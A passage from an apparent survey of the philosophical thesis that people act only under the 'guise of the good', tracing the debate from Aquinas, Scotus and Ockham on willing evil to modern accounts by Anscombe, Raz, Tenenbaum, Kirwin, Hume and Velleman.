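Such a man knowingly wills something bad, though not for its own sake. Aquinas still attributes a kind of ignorance to him, because he doesn't know that this evil is not worth accepting for that good. He would agree with everything we could tell him about his act, including that it is wrong, so his ignorance doesn't show that Socrates was right. He is mistaken about how much the wrong matters, and this mistake comes from what he loves. Aquinas denies that such ignorance excuses a sin or makes it less serious.

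Aquinas considers sinning from malice worse than sinning from passion, for three reasons. The wrong belongs more fully to the person's own will. It also lasts longer, and Aquinas follows Aristotle in comparing the malicious man to someone with a chronic disease and the passionate man to someone who is ill from time to time. Finally, the malicious man has the wrong purposes to begin with, while the passionate man's purposes are good except when passion interrupts them. Malice often comes from a bad habit, which makes wrongdoing feel natural. It can also appear when an obstacle goes away. For example, someone who behaved well only because he feared hell sins without any inner resistance once he convinces himself that he will escape it.

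Much ordinary wrongdoing fits this description better than it fits ignorance or passion. An embezzler may have planned for months, calmly and knowing that the theft was illegal. But while the lustful man would gladly take his pleasure without the offence, some wrongdoers would not. If the owner of the pear tree had told Augustine and his friends to help themselves, they would probably have lost interest. Aquinas would have to say that the good they wanted was a thrill they could get only by doing wrong.

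### The devil's sin

A bad choice made from malice comes from a disordered love, which itself needs explaining. If an earlier sin caused it, that sin needs explaining too. Aquinas says we eventually reach a first sin that no earlier sin caused. Theologians had an example in the devil, whom they believed to be a fallen angel. An angel has no body and therefore no passions to cloud its judgment, and before its first sin it could not have had any bad habits.

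In *The malice of the angels with regard to sin*, Aquinas considers an objection that relies on the guise of the good. People desire only what is good or looks good. An angel that has not yet sinned makes no mistakes, so whatever looks good to it is truly good. But nobody sins by desiring what is truly good, so no angel could ever have sinned.

Aquinas replies that a choice can go wrong in two ways. Someone can choose a thing that is bad in itself, such as adultery, and this always involves some error. Or she can choose a good thing without regard to a rule she ought to follow, as when a person prays but ignores the order the Church has laid down for prayer. She need not have any false beliefs to go wrong in this second way, because she only has to overlook something she should consider. According to Aquinas, the devil sinned in the second way.

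Aquinas thinks the devil wanted happiness, not equality with God. The devil knew that equality was impossible, and Aquinas adds that nothing wants to become another kind of thing, just as a donkey doesn't want to be a horse. Angels had a natural happiness from the beginning, but they could have the greater happiness of seeing God only as a gift. The devil either settled for what he could achieve by himself or wanted the greater happiness by his own power. In both cases he wanted something good, unlike Milton's Satan, who adopts evil as his good.

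The devil is to blame because he could have considered the rule and did not, but we still have to explain why he did not. If he ignored it on purpose, he must have seen some good in ignoring it, so he had already sinned and that choice needs explaining too. If it merely slipped his mind, he seems guilty of an oversight at most. Aquinas could answer with a more general point about sin from the *Summa Theologiae*. A sin is an act, and like any other act it can have a direct cause. It is also disordered, meaning that it lacks something, and whatever causes the act can cause this lack indirectly, because the lack comes with the act. So the devil did not have to aim at ignoring the rule. He aimed at happiness and went ahead without considering the rule, although he could have considered it.

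This explains well how someone could do wrong for the first time without already wanting something bad, but not why one angel sinned and another, who understood just as much, did not. Aquinas can say that a free choice has no further explanation. But then the good that the angels perceived did not determine what they did, and his Franciscan critics thought much the same was true of every free choice.

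### Scotus on advantage and justice

John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan theologian who died in 1308, took from Anselm of Canterbury the idea that the will has two basic inclinations, which he called the affection for advantage and the affection for justice. Schumacher argues in *The Two-Wills Theory in the Franciscan Tradition* that Scotus changed Anselm's idea considerably. *The moderating will in John Duns Scotus* defines the affection for advantage as the inclination to love a thing as suitable to us, and the affection for justice as the inclination to love it for its own sake. For example, I may love a friend because she is good company, or I may love her for her own sake.

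Scotus imagines a being with only the affection for advantage. It would inevitably want whatever was most to its advantage. Such a being might be very intelligent, but it would be no more to blame for its greed than a plant is for growing toward the light. The affection for justice lets us restrain our desire for advantage, and Scotus thinks our freedom consists in this ability. A person who grasps at too much is therefore to blame, because she could have restrained herself.

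Scotus disagrees with Aquinas about happiness. Aquinas holds that we will everything for the sake of our own complete fulfilment, while Scotus thinks we can care about something regardless of what it does for us. But according to *Scotus on Morality and Nature*, he also holds that every act of will comes from one of the two affections. If so, every act still aims at something advantageous or good in itself, as the guise of the good requires.

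Scotus also denies that we will happiness necessarily. Medieval writers distinguished between willing an object (*velle*), actively willing against it (*nolle*), and simply not willing it (*non velle*). Soliani (2023), in *Velle malum sub ratione mali*, a history of the claim that people can will evil as evil, quotes an argument from one of Scotus's late disputations. A power that acts on an object necessarily keeps acting on it for as long as it can. But people in this life don't keep willing their ultimate end for as long as they could, even when they have it in mind, so they don't will it necessarily.

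A follower of Aquinas will reply that people stop willing happiness only when they stop thinking about it, which Aquinas already allows. But even if Scotus is right that they can stop willing it while still thinking about it, someone who refrains from willing happiness is not therefore willing misery. She does nothing about her happiness, so she is not an example of someone who acts without seeing good in what she does.

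Scholars dispute whether Scotus also thought that we can will evil as evil. In his *Ordinatio*, the revised version of his lectures, he says nobody has proved that we can't will something in which we find no good, or that we can't reject something in which we find nothing bad. Soliani takes him to accept the usual view but to think that its defenders had not argued for it well enough.

Scotus discusses malice in another passage of the *Ordinatio*. Soliani places it in distinction 44 of the second book and Braekman (2019), in *Ockham et la possibilité de vouloir le mal sub ratione mali*, in distinction 43, but they quote the same Latin. Scotus says that *even if* we don't suppose that anyone can will evil under the aspect of evil, we can still make sense of sins of malice. Someone commits such a sin when she does wrong out of her own freedom, without being tempted by passion or misled by error.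 He adds that she does not tend toward evil in so far as it is evil.

Braekman reports two readings of Scotus. Tobias Hoffmann concludes that Scotus thought nobody can will evil as evil. Guido Alliney thinks that for Scotus people can choose something even when no good in it justifies the choice, but can't choose it because it is wicked. The remark about malice seems to count against Alliney's reading, although Scotus makes it while supposing, perhaps only for the sake of argument, that nobody can will evil as evil. So Scotus left the more radical view open, but these passages don't show that he held it.

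### Ockham on willing evil as evil

William of Ockham, an English Franciscan of the next generation, did hold it. In his commentary on the *Sentences*, the standard theology textbook of the time, he says that a person can will her ultimate end, not will it, or reject it, whether she thinks of it in general or in particular, and whether she is in this life or in heaven. Scotus had argued only that she can refrain from willing it. For Ockham, the will's object is anything that someone can will, rather than the good. This excludes only what is inconceivable or could not exist.

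Ockham's argument about evil is in the eighth of his *Quaestiones variae*, where he distinguishes two senses of "good". The first covers the honourable, the useful and the pleasant, and the second covers whatever someone wills or could will. In the second sense, nobody can will anything except as good, but that is true by definition, as it was on Hobbes's use of the word. In the first sense, he says, we can will something bad that is neither really nor apparently good, and we can reject something good that is neither really nor apparently bad.

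Ockham argues for this with the example of worshipping foreign gods. Suppose someone correctly judges with her intellect that this is bad. If she can still will it, Ockham has made his point. If she can't, she can never sin by worshipping foreign gods, because that sin requires willing against right reason. Since people obviously can commit it, they can will what is really bad and also appears bad to them.

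It is unclear how much Ockham means to prove by saying that we can will evil as evil. Braekman points out that Ockham defines moral goodness by right reason and God's commands. To will evil as evil is then to do knowingly what one ought not to do, and Ockham can accept that the sinner finds it pleasant. On this reading, he disagrees with Aquinas mostly about terminology. Aquinas's malicious man also knows that his act is wrong, and when Aquinas says that he wills it under the aspect of good, he means only that the man sees something pleasant or profitable in it.

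But Ockham's list of goods includes the useful and the pleasant. If an act does not appear good in any of these ways, the person who wills it sees no point in it, and she is a counterexample to the guise of the good. Although Ockham's words support this stronger reading, his argument supports only the weaker one. Someone may think it wrong to worship foreign gods and still do it to please the king. She judges the act bad, just as in Ockham's example, but she also sees something useful in it.

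### Does blame require this power?

Ockham's strongest reason for his view is that morality makes no sense without it. The argument goes something like this:

1. We can blame a person for an act only if she did it freely and knew that it was wrong.
2. If she can will only what her intellect presents as good, her intellect settles what she wills.
3. How things look to her intellect is not up to her, unless she influenced it by an earlier choice, and then we can ask the same question about that choice.
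4. So if anyone is ever to blame, people must be able to will what their intellect presents as bad.

Other theologians had made similar points about merit. Soliani cites Henry Harclay, who said that if our reasoning determined our choices, we would deserve no credit for them. Peter John Olivi, an earlier Franciscan, thought that a person earns merit only if she is also able to sin. Ockham adds that a will that had to follow reason would be no freer than an animal's appetite.

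Ockham also applies the point about earlier choices to ignorance. If someone doesn't know he is doing wrong because he never bothered to find out, we blame him for choosing not to find out. If he looked into the matter properly and still got it wrong, he is innocent. Ockham even thinks such a person acts well when he follows his mistaken conscience, and would sin by going against it.

A Thomist can accept most of this and deny the second step. Like the woman with the bitter medicine, a man tempted to steal sees something good in either course, so how things look to him does not settle what he does. He can take the money because he wants it, or leave it because taking it is wrong. If he takes it, he does what he knows to be wrong, and he could have done otherwise. That is enough to blame him, even though he saw something good in the money. If he had seen nothing good in it, we would be more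 inclined to think he was ill.

So the argument from freedom works against the Socratic view that we always do what we judge best, but not against the guise of the good in its usual form. Ockham could reply that the Thomist leaves the man a choice only between goods, and that we are not fully free unless we can also turn away from the good altogether. But Aquinas says in the *Summa Theologica* that the angels in heaven, who cannot sin, are freer than we are. He regards the ability to choose badly as a weakness in how we use our freedom.

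Soliani quotes the sixteenth-century Dominican Domingo de Soto, who compares wanting to assenting. We can't assent to a statement unless it appears true to us, and we can't want a thing unless it appears good. If someone could look at an empty cup and believe it was full, we wouldn't say she had more freedom of thought than other people. Philip Melanchthon, on the other side of the Reformation, agreed with Soto. He said that if people could will evil with no aspect of good, they would have no more reason to find rest in God than in the bull of Phalaris, the bronze bull in which a Greek tyrant roasted his victims. Both complain that a choice made for no apparent good is unintelligible. Nothing about the thing chosen explains why the person chose it, so it is hard to see how the choice is more her own than a twitch would be.

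Some of Ockham's successors thought a person might make such a choice to test her own freedom. The Dominican Robert Holcot reports, without agreeing, that some of his contemporaries thought a person could will even her own eternal damnation for this reason. Two centuries later John Mair, a Scottish theologian in Paris, called it "not improbable" that someone could reject happiness as an experiment. But Marsilius of Inghen had already seen in the fourteenth century that someone who does wrong to test her freedom is pursuing a good, the exercise of her freedom. If Augustine stole the pears to act as if no law applied to him, he was pursuing a good too.

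Jérôme de Hangest, who taught at about the same time as Mair, avoided this difficulty, but his view has other serious problems. He thought that the will's formal object is indifferent to good and evil, but he also held that things suit us or fail to suit us only because we will or reject them. The second claim has the same drawback as Hobbes's use of "good", and it also means that we can't say a person chose something although it was bad.

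Ockham does not need to explain the choice by its object, because he thinks the person's will is the main cause of what she wills. He thinks we know this from experience, since we find that we can go against any judgment of reason. This is a fair reply to Soto and Melanchthon, because showing that a choice is unintelligible doesn't prove that nobody ever makes it. But experience mostly shows that we can act against our better judgment. It is much harder to learn from experience that we once did something on purpose and saw no good in it. Augustine spent several pages on one theft and could not decide whether he had seen any good in it.

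## The modern defence from the agent's reasons

Augustine assumed that crimes have motives, and modern defenders of the guise of the good start from a similar assumption. They hold that an action is intentional, rather than a reflex or an accident, because the agent does it for a reason. They take a reason to be something that counts in favour of the action. If both claims are true, we can conclude, without premises about God or about why stones fall, that anyone who acts intentionally sees something good in her action.

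### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) examines three things together: saying what one is going to do, acting intentionally, and the intention with which one acts. She holds that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. Suppose I ask why you are tapping the table. If you say you didn't realise you were, you reject my question, and you are not tapping intentionally. If you say you are checking whether the table is hollow, you accept it.

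The reason someone gives for an action often invites another question. In his handbook chapter *The Guise of the Good*, Tenenbaum imagines someone pumping water so that it will flow another mile south. We naturally ask why he wants that. If he says the water will reach children who otherwise have no clean water, we don't need to ask why he wants them to have it. Anscombe calls a description that ends the questions in this way a desirability characterisation. It need not be noble, and "because it's fun" would also do.

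Anscombe imagines a person who wants a saucer of mud and can't say what he wants it for. We don't understand him, but perhaps only because he has named a thing without saying what he wants to do with it. Her other example avoids this problem. Someone hunts out all the green books in his house and spreads them carefully on the roof. When we ask why, he says "for no particular reason" or "I just thought I would". We know exactly what he did but still can't make sense of it.

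These examples don't show that he acted unintentionally. In the draft paper *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, Kirwin points out that Anscombe herself accepts "no particular reason" as an answer to her question. That is a good answer from someone who brushes her fingers along a wall as she passes, but it sounds wrong from the man on the roof because he has gone to so much trouble. Still, he knows what he is doing and does it with care. The example shows that we expect a desirability characterisation from someone who does something like this, but we need a further argument to show that he couldn't have acted intentionally without one.

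Anscombe also restricts what can count as a good. Bond (1981), in *On Desiring the Desirable*, quotes her as saying that the good an agent has in mind "must really be one of the many forms of good". On this view, Aquinas's man who takes poison for honey is wrong about what he is eating, but he could not also be wrong that sweetness is attractive.

Most defenders are less strict. Raz (2008), in *On the Guise of the Good*, considers a racist who acts to keep his race pure. Raz thinks racial purity has no value. But the racist may still act under the guise of the good if he treats purity as counting in favour of an action and cares whether it is consistent with other things he values. This allows for mistakes about what is good as well as mistakes of fact. It also makes the saucer of mud example harder to use, because a man might be just as wrong about the value of mud.

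### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn's best-known example is a man who turns on any radio he comes across. According to Tenenbaum, the man is simply disposed to turn radios on, and does not want to hear music or get anything else from having them on.

The example challenges the Humean theory of motivation, which explains an action by a desire and a belief about means and doesn't require the desire to present anything as good. If a desire is just a disposition to bring something about, the man has one. He also believes that turning the knob will switch on the radio, so he meets the theory's conditions. But Quinn argues that his disposition does not rationalise his action, meaning that it does not show why the action makes sense. It explains his behaviour much as a strong spring explains why a door keeps swinging shut. A defender of the guise of the good will say that he lacks any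 sense of a point in having the radio on.

Orsi's survey reports that even Kieran Setiya, a critic of the thesis, finds it appealing partly because it seems to fill a gap in explanations of action. Suppose someone uses eye drops because she wants to rest her eyes and believes the drops will help. The guise of the good would add that she sees a good reason to rest them.

Quinn's example is persuasive as a case against treating a disposition as a reason, since nobody would advise the man to turn on a radio because he is disposed to. It is less persuasive as a case of someone acting unintentionally, a conclusion that Tenenbaum introduces with "arguably". If the knob sticks, the man can turn it harder, and if the batteries are flat, he can buy new ones. A Humean can admit that the man is very odd and still say that he turns on radios on purpose.

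### From her reason to a good reason

Both Anscombe's and Quinn's examples depend on a step from "she acts for a reason" to "she sees it as a good reason". Orsi remarks that the step seems immediate, since it is hard to see how else her reasons could appear to her. But "her reason" can mean either what she acts on or what she thinks justifies the action. If a man shouts at a waiter because his soup is cold, the cold soup is his reason in the first sense but may not be in the second. Setiya holds that someone can knowingly act on a consideration without thinking that it favours the action at all. A defender has to explain why, from the agent's own point of view, acting on a consideration must involve seeing it as favouring the action.

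Davidson thinks an intention is itself an evaluation, so I can't intend to do something without judging it desirable. Suppose I want to stay in bed because it is warm, and want to get up because I have a train to catch. Each desire is an evaluation of one course in one respect. When I decide to get up, I judge that getting up is desirable, without adding "in so far as I have a train to catch". Davidson calls this an all-out judgment and identifies it with my intention. He also thinks, against Anscombe, that my reasons can cause my action.

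This gives a natural account of deliberation, in which we weigh evaluations and end up with another evaluation. But someone who doubts that people must see good in what they do can reply that deliberation ends in a decision, and that deciding to get up isn't the same as judging it desirable. Weak-willed people, for example, seem to decide to do one thing while judging that another would be better.

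Raz does not identify intention with an evaluative judgment. He sets out the thesis as three propositions and a conclusion:

1. Intentional actions are actions that people do for reasons, as they see those reasons.
2. If we specify the intention that makes an action intentional, we identify the main features of the agent's reasons.
3. A fact is a reason for an action because it shows that the action has some value.
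4. So when people act intentionally, they act in and because of a belief that there is some good in what they do.

Raz says that we can mostly ignore the proposition about specifying intentions, but he amends the claim that people always act for reasons. In one of his examples, Ignatius puts a bomb on a passenger plane to destroy incriminating documents, knowing that everyone on board will die. Raz thinks that Ignatius kills the passengers intentionally without seeing any reason to kill them. The amended claim therefore requires the agent to see a reason either for the act itself or for another act by which he knowingly does it. Ignatius meets this condition because he sees a reason to destroy the documents.

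*Reasons, Desire and Intentional Actions* raises a more general doubt, that people plausibly do some things intentionally but for no reason. Raz agrees, and gives the example of running a hand through one's hair while thinking. He therefore limits the thesis to actions done with what he calls an independent intention, one that a person can also have while doing something else, like his own intention to finish his paper. Even then, he allows some exceptions.

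### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if people act for what they see as reasons, and reasons are facts that show some value, it doesn't follow that people believe their actions have value. A thirsty hiker who has never heard of hydrogen can believe that there is water in a stream without believing that there is H2O in it, even though water is H2O. Likewise, she can think that something is a reason without thinking that it shows any value, even if all reasons do.

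Raz answers that the connection between reasons and value is conceptual. If Johnny believes that his brother is a bachelor, and knows what the word means, we can say without separate evidence that he believes his brother is unmarried. Raz thinks we can similarly attribute a belief in some value to anyone who believes that she has a reason and isn't confused about what a reason is. So his argument needs the thesis to be a conceptual truth. If people had to discover the connection between reasons and value, as they did the composition of water, the hiker's case would be the better comparison.

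Raz holds that the agent need not be thinking about value, or even have a word for it. People can believe things without thinking about them, as Raz believes that his mother was thirty when he was born, though he had probably not thought about it for twenty years. He also describes a miner who votes against closing a colliery and says he has no hope of keeping it open, only principles. The miner might deny that his vote does any good, but he thinks his principles require it, and in Raz's broad sense of "value" being required by principles is a way for the vote to have value.

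A grown man who plays at being a fish is a harder case. He slaps the bathwater with his palm and explains that this is what fish do. The suggestion that there was some value in this may puzzle him. Raz still thinks the man believes there was some good in it, since playing at being a fish is obviously fun. But Raz admits that attributing this belief to him depends crucially on the guise of the good itself. This is reasonable if we already have grounds to accept the thesis, but then his case can't be one of those grounds.

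### Deciding rather than being pushed

So we still need an argument that people who act for reasons see them as good reasons. Raz starts with Anscombe's point that people who act intentionally know what they are doing. This knowledge is not enough to make an action intentional, since a person who slips on ice may also know that she is falling. A person who acts intentionally also acts *because of* what she believes about her action, and her beliefs guide it until she finishes. Raz thinks this suggests that she approves of the action, and value is what we approve of. He compares intention with fear, which is partly a belief that one is in danger.

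The radio man shows why this isn't quite enough. He also knows what he is doing, and his belief that he is turning on a radio guides his hand, but he doesn't have to approve of having the radio on.

Raz's more detailed argument is better. Suppose Jill kills Jim, and there are three explanations: she was jealous of him, a sudden rage made her do it, or she did it to inherit his money. All three may be true, and each explains what drew her toward killing him, but Raz thinks only the inheritance explains why she *decided* to do it and didn't resist. Jealousy and rage might even explain how she lost control and killed him by accident.

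Jill also has to weigh the inheritance against other considerations. If she learned that she would never sleep again after the murder, she would have to consider whether the money was still worth it. According to Raz, anyone who acts for a reason must be able to judge how important an action's good features are compared with its bad ones. This argument doesn't depend on whether other people find her intelligible, and it fits most actions that we think about first. A Humean will say that when Jill compares the money with her sleep, she only finds out which she wants more. Raz would reply that this makes her a spectator of her own desires, when she has to decide what to do.

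Someone might accept that Jill sees a reason to kill Jim but deny that she sees any *value* in it. Raz imagines that Ben jumps because it is the only way to save his life, and that someone asks Ben whether there is any good in that. The question sounds silly, which may suggest that "value" adds nothing to "reason".

Raz responds by changing the case. If Ben knew that people were waiting below to torture him and then kill him, saving his life for the moment would be no reason to jump. If he could save his life only by betraying his colleagues to a murderous regime, he would have a reason to do so but a stronger reason not to. To tell these cases apart, Ben must understand something about what is good about staying alive. Raz adds that we count reasons by the goods they involve, so if one action would save both a life and a beautiful painting, we have two reasons to do it.

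Alex Gregory prefers to speak of a "guise of reasons", partly because some people act for what they take to be good reasons without aiming at any good they could specify. Kirwin accepts either wording. She cares about whether agents have to see anything that supports their actions, and Gregory and Raz agree on that question.

### Believing something good and taking it to be good

Raz holds the content version of the thesis. Suppose I decide to go for a walk. On the content version, I believe there is something good about going, and this belief is part of why I go. On the attitude version, which Tenenbaum prefers, I don't need a further thought about goodness, because intending to do something is already a way of taking it to be good.

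We may wonder what this "taking" is if it isn't a belief. Tenenbaum replies that we need the same notion to understand belief. If I believe that it is raining, I take it to be true that it is raining. This can't require a second belief, that it is true that it is raining, because the second belief would require a third, and so on. At some point I must take something to be true just by believing it, and Tenenbaum thinks that I similarly take an action to be good just by intending it.

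The content version demands more of the agent, since she needs an evaluative belief for everything she intends. It also treats practical reasoning as ordinary reasoning about a special subject, what to do. Anscombe joked that on such a view we might as well have a special "mince-pie syllogism" for reasoning about mince pies. On the attitude version, practical reasoning is a different kind of reasoning and can end in an action instead of a belief about one.

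But the attitude version is at greater risk of being trivial. If "taking a walk to be good" means only that I am moved to go for one, then "good" is being used as Hobbes used it. The attitude version avoids this only if an intention can be wrong in some way.

### Good and truth

Tenenbaum finds it in the comparison with belief. Beliefs are correct only if they are true, and he proposes that intentions are correct only if what we intend is good. He develops the parallel like this:

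| | Working out what is so | Working out what to do |
|---|---|---|
| How things seem, before we endorse anything | Appearance | Desire |
| What we endorse | Belief | Intention or intentional action |
| Formal object | The true | The good |
| What valid reasoning preserves | Truth | Goodness |
| Success | True belief that is not true by accident | Good action that is not good by accident |

According to a review, *Appearances of the Good* holds that our desires give us various perspectives on the good, and that a rational agent forms a general conception of the good in light of them. A desire can mislead us, and we can go on wanting something we know is worthless, just as a stick in water still looks bent when we know it is straight.

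This improves on Aquinas's comparison with sight. It explains how a person can aim at the good and miss it, just as someone who believes a falsehood aims at the truth and misses it. It also treats thinking and acting as two uses of the same rational powers. Tenenbaum says that we could accept the guise of the good without accepting this picture of belief, but that we would then lose an important reason to accept the thesis.

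The best evidence for the picture of belief is a puzzle named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. It is very strange to say, "It's raining, but I don't believe it." If good is to desire as truth is to belief, there should be a similar puzzle about desire. Orsi reports that Tenenbaum once suggested it would be paradoxical to say that I desire to use eye drops but there is nothing good about using them.

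That sounds much less strange, as it should if a desire is like an appearance, because we can say without paradox that the stick looks bent but isn't. So we should look for the puzzle in intention. "I'm going to use these drops, though there is nothing good about using them" does sound odd, and we would want to ask why. But people say such things about the last spoonful of a pudding they have stopped enjoying. We think they are being silly, but we don't usually think they have contradicted themselves.

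Tenenbaum could reply that they take finishing the pudding to be good in *intending* it, even though they *believe* there is nothing good about it. The attitude version allows this, since the evaluation in an intention isn't a belief. But if that evaluation can so easily conflict with what the agent believes, the puzzle about belief no longer gives us much reason to think intentions contain an evaluation.

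### A rational animal's own good

Boyle and Lavin (2010), in *Goodness and Desire*, think we should look at what it is for anything alive to act. Like Aquinas, they treat human action as a special case of something more general. Their argument, in outline, is this:

1. When a living thing moves or changes itself, we explain this by an end. This applies even to plants when they feed and grow.
2. Only something with a form, or nature, can have ends in this sense. Its form helps to explain what it does and also sets a standard of what is good for it.
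3. A rational animal acts from a conception of itself, which includes, at least implicitly, a conception of its own form.
4. So a rational animal pursues what it pursues as good.

Tenenbaum illustrates the idea with a cat. Hunting mice is good for a cat because it is part of what cats are, and the cat doesn't need to know this. People, by contrast, act from an idea of their own good. He quotes Boyle and Lavin's description of a rational agent's capacity to act as "a capacity to pursue what it takes to be good".

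Most of this argument resembles Aquinas's. He also moved from things without knowledge to animals and then to people, explained a thing's good by what completes its nature, and thought that only a rational creature grasps an end as an end. But Boyle and Lavin begin with living things, so they don't have to attribute ends to stones and fire. They also don't argue that anyone must have directed the cat toward mice.

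Their argument faces some of the same objections, since natural selection can explain why cats hunt as well as why leaves protect fruit. Boyle and Lavin know that most philosophers today would explain desire in a similar way. On the usual view, a desire is a state that causes certain movements, and evolution explains why our desires tend to be good for us. That view doesn't imply that a person must see what she desires as good. Boyle and Lavin therefore argue against this whole approach to action, though they admit that they can't make a conclusive case for their alternative. If they are right, someone can't add the guise of the good to her theory of action, or remove it, without changing the rest of the theory.

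They also think that counterexamples can't refute the thesis directly. To be sure that a person desires something without regarding it as good, we would already have to know exactly when each description applies, which is what the thesis is about. This is a fair point, but it applies equally to examples that support the thesis. If we can't trust our reactions to people who seem to see no good in what they do, we should also be careful about our reactions to the man with the green books.

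The step to rational animals raises a further problem, because someone can have an accurate idea of what he is doing that includes nothing about his good. The radio man, for example, knows that he is turning on radios. Boyle and Lavin could reply that he is making bad use of his capacity to act, and compare him to a cat that takes no interest in mice. That would explain what the capacity is for, but it would not show that people see good in everything they do with it.

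### The agent's own point of view

Kirwin argues that this weaker conclusion is the right one. Setiya points out that people can act for reasons that are not good reasons, and infers that a person can know this about her own reason while she acts on it. Kirwin objects that what is true of other people may not be true of ourselves. People often believe things that are false, but it doesn't follow that I can believe something while admitting that it is false. Tenenbaum makes much the same reply.

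Unlike Tenenbaum, Kirwin thinks that people sometimes act while seeing no good in what they do. She imagines someone who buys overpriced nonsense to prove to herself that she is interesting and tasteful, while thinking how ridiculous this is. Nothing compels her to buy it, but she thinks about her own action as she might think about a silly colleague's. Kirwin calls this a form of alienation.

The shopper can tell us why she is buying it. But because she thinks her reason is worthless, we can ask again, "Then why are you doing it?" She can only repeat her first answer. Kirwin thinks that the second question is still Anscombe's original one, and that the shopper has not fully answered it.

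When I don't understand someone else's action, I may simply be missing something, and her action may be perfectly in order. But the shopper's own understanding of her action is part of what makes it intentional. If it makes no sense to her, Kirwin argues, it is less fully intentional. On Kirwin's view, seeing some good in an action is a feature of exemplary intentional actions, not a necessary condition of acting intentionally, and someone who acts without it acts intentionally only in a defective way. This view allows for the shopper's case, but, as with reading the thesis like "birds lay eggs", we can't use it to determine whether any particular action aims at a perceived good.

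Kirwin still has to show that what the shopper lacks is a perceived good. She borrows from Setiya the case of a woman who drinks coffee because she loves Sophocles. This baffles us, even if we hear that the woman thinks it is a good reason. Kirwin agrees, but says that it would make sense to the woman herself if she sincerely thought so and could explain why. For example, the winner of a coffee-drinking contest might get to choose which tragedian will have a statue outside the new Classics building. But this explanation makes her intelligible to us too, because we can see how drinking the coffee might get her something worth having. The example therefore supports Anscombe's stricter demand, that others be able to recognise the good, at least as much as it supports the claim that the woman's own conviction is enough.

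A critic may also say that the shopper's action is an ordinary intentional action and that she only lacks wholeheartedness. Kirwin replies that the shopper lacks the sense that she herself is the one doing it, and that this sense is what agency is. This is plausible for someone who scolds herself at the till, but less plausible for the radio man if he is content. He might turn on every radio he finds without wondering why and without feeling alienated from what he does. Kirwin would have to say that he is alienated without noticing it, or admit that he acts as fully as anyone and sees no good in what he does.

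## The modern case that people can act without seeing any good

If the contented radio man acts as fully as anyone, then seeing good in an action isn't part of what makes it intentional, and we need another account of what does. Kirwin suggests that opponents of the guise of the good start from the thought that people often act from malice, hatred, despair and apathy. But a defender can usually redescribe such cases as aiming at some perceived good, as Augustine tried to do with the pears. In a review of Tenenbaum's *Appearances of the Good*, Kieran Setiya remarks that philosophers often assume the thesis is false as dogmatically as others assume it is true. The better opponents avoid this dogmatism by explaining what desire and action are and showing that the explanation doesn't require a perceived good.

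### Hobbes and Hume

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes reverses the traditional view that people want things because they see good in them. He holds that "good" is a man's word for whatever he wants, so a man calls a pear good because he wants it.

Philosophers disagree about which side this puts Hobbes on. Tenenbaum counts him as a critic of the thesis in his handbook chapter *The Guise of the Good*, while Yao (2019), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, lists him among its adherents. Both classifications are understandable because Hobbes agrees that people call whatever they desire "good" but denies that they desire it because it seems good.

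Orsi's antibiotic example shows that "worth having" doesn't just mean "wanted". But someone could reject Hobbes's definition and still think that wanting comes first.

According to *The Tablet of Our Overcomings* (Sandis 2021), Nietzsche thought that we see things as good because we desire them, and that we value them more the harder we have to strive for them. This is plausible for a woman who has trained for years to climb a mountain. It explains why she values the summit more than she used to, but not why she wanted to climb it to begin with. Nietzsche could answer that she just wanted to, and a defender of the guise of the good would have to show that she couldn't have wanted to without seeing some good in it.

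Hume goes further, writing in the *Treatise* that a passion is "an original existence" and has no "representative quality". My belief that the shop is open can be wrong because it represents the shop as being a certain way. But being angry, he thinks, no more represents something than being sick or more than five feet tall does. If he is right, a desire can't present its object as good, or as anything else. A defender of the guise of the good could still say, with Raz, that people who act also *believe* there is some good in what they do. Hume would then ask why they need this belief if the passion is enough to move them.

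Hume goes too far in denying that passions are about anything, since people are usually angry at someone, and a desire is always a desire for something. His modern followers accept that desires have objects, but still deny that wanting something includes any evaluation of it.

### A desire as a disposition

On the account that many Humeans now hold:

*To desire that p is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about that p.*

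For example, a man wants to know the time and believes he can find out by looking at his watch, so he looks. We explain his desire by what it leads him to do, much as we explain a glass's fragility by what would happen if we dropped it. In his survey *The Guise of the Good*, Orsi says that on the Humean theory, it is for an observer to judge whether such an action is rational, and the agent doesn't have to aim at being rational.

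This account makes it easy to say when a desire succeeds. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) quote Dennis Stampe's remark that desire satisfaction is "truth by a different name", and call the idea widely shared. On this view, my desire for coffee succeeds if I get coffee, even if coffee is bad for me. Tenenbaum's parallel with belief is stricter, since it makes an intention correct only if what I intend is good.

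Defenders can object that Quinn's radio man is disposed to turn on radios but has no reason to, and a Humean can reply that he still wants to turn them on. But the dispositional account of desire doesn't by itself refute the guise of the good. In *The Guise of Reasons*, Gregory (2013) treats a desire as any state that can move us to act, yet thinks that our beliefs about reasons limit what we can desire. These views are compatible because knowing what a state does doesn't tell us what else is true of everyone who has it. An opponent therefore needs a separate argument that desire involves no evaluation.

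### Velleman on belief and desire

David Velleman's 1992 paper *The Guise of the Good* contains the best-known argument that people can act without seeing any good in what they do. He thinks philosophers accepted the thesis that every action aims at a perceived good because they wanted to combine two accounts of action. On one, a desire and a belief cause the action. On the other, the agent acts because she grasps something that counts in favour of it. Suppose a man looks at his watch because he wants to know the time and believes that looking will tell him. Neither the content of his desire, "I know the time", nor the content of his belief, "looking at my watch will tell me the time", counts in favour of looking. If he had dreaded knowing the time, the same belief would have led him to ignore his watch.

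Davidson combines the two accounts by expressing desires as evaluations. In his example, a cook wants to improve the taste of a stew and believes that sage will do so. Davidson says the natural expression of the cook's desire is something like "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew", which supports adding sage.

Velleman objects that a small child wants things long before she has the concept of a thing being worth wanting. Davidson could answer that the evaluation only expresses her desire and doesn't have to be in her mind. But then the desire can move her to act even if she hasn't grasped anything that justifies the action.

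The attitude version of the thesis avoids this difficulty, because on that version desiring something is already a way of regarding it as good. Velleman considers it an improvement, but argues against it as follows:

1. Belief regards its object as true, but so do assuming and fantasising. If I fantasise that I have won the lottery, I imagine it as something that has happened.
2. A fantasy doesn't justify anything. So regarding something as true, in this sense, isn't yet judging that it is true.
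3. Belief is a judgment because it also aims at truth. We hold a belief while the evidence supports it, and are disposed to drop it when the evidence goes against it.
4. Desire regards its object as something to be brought about, but so do wishing and hoping.
5. So a desire would be a judgment that its object is good only if it also aimed at getting right what is really to be brought about.
6. Desire has no such aim. It aims only at what is attainable.
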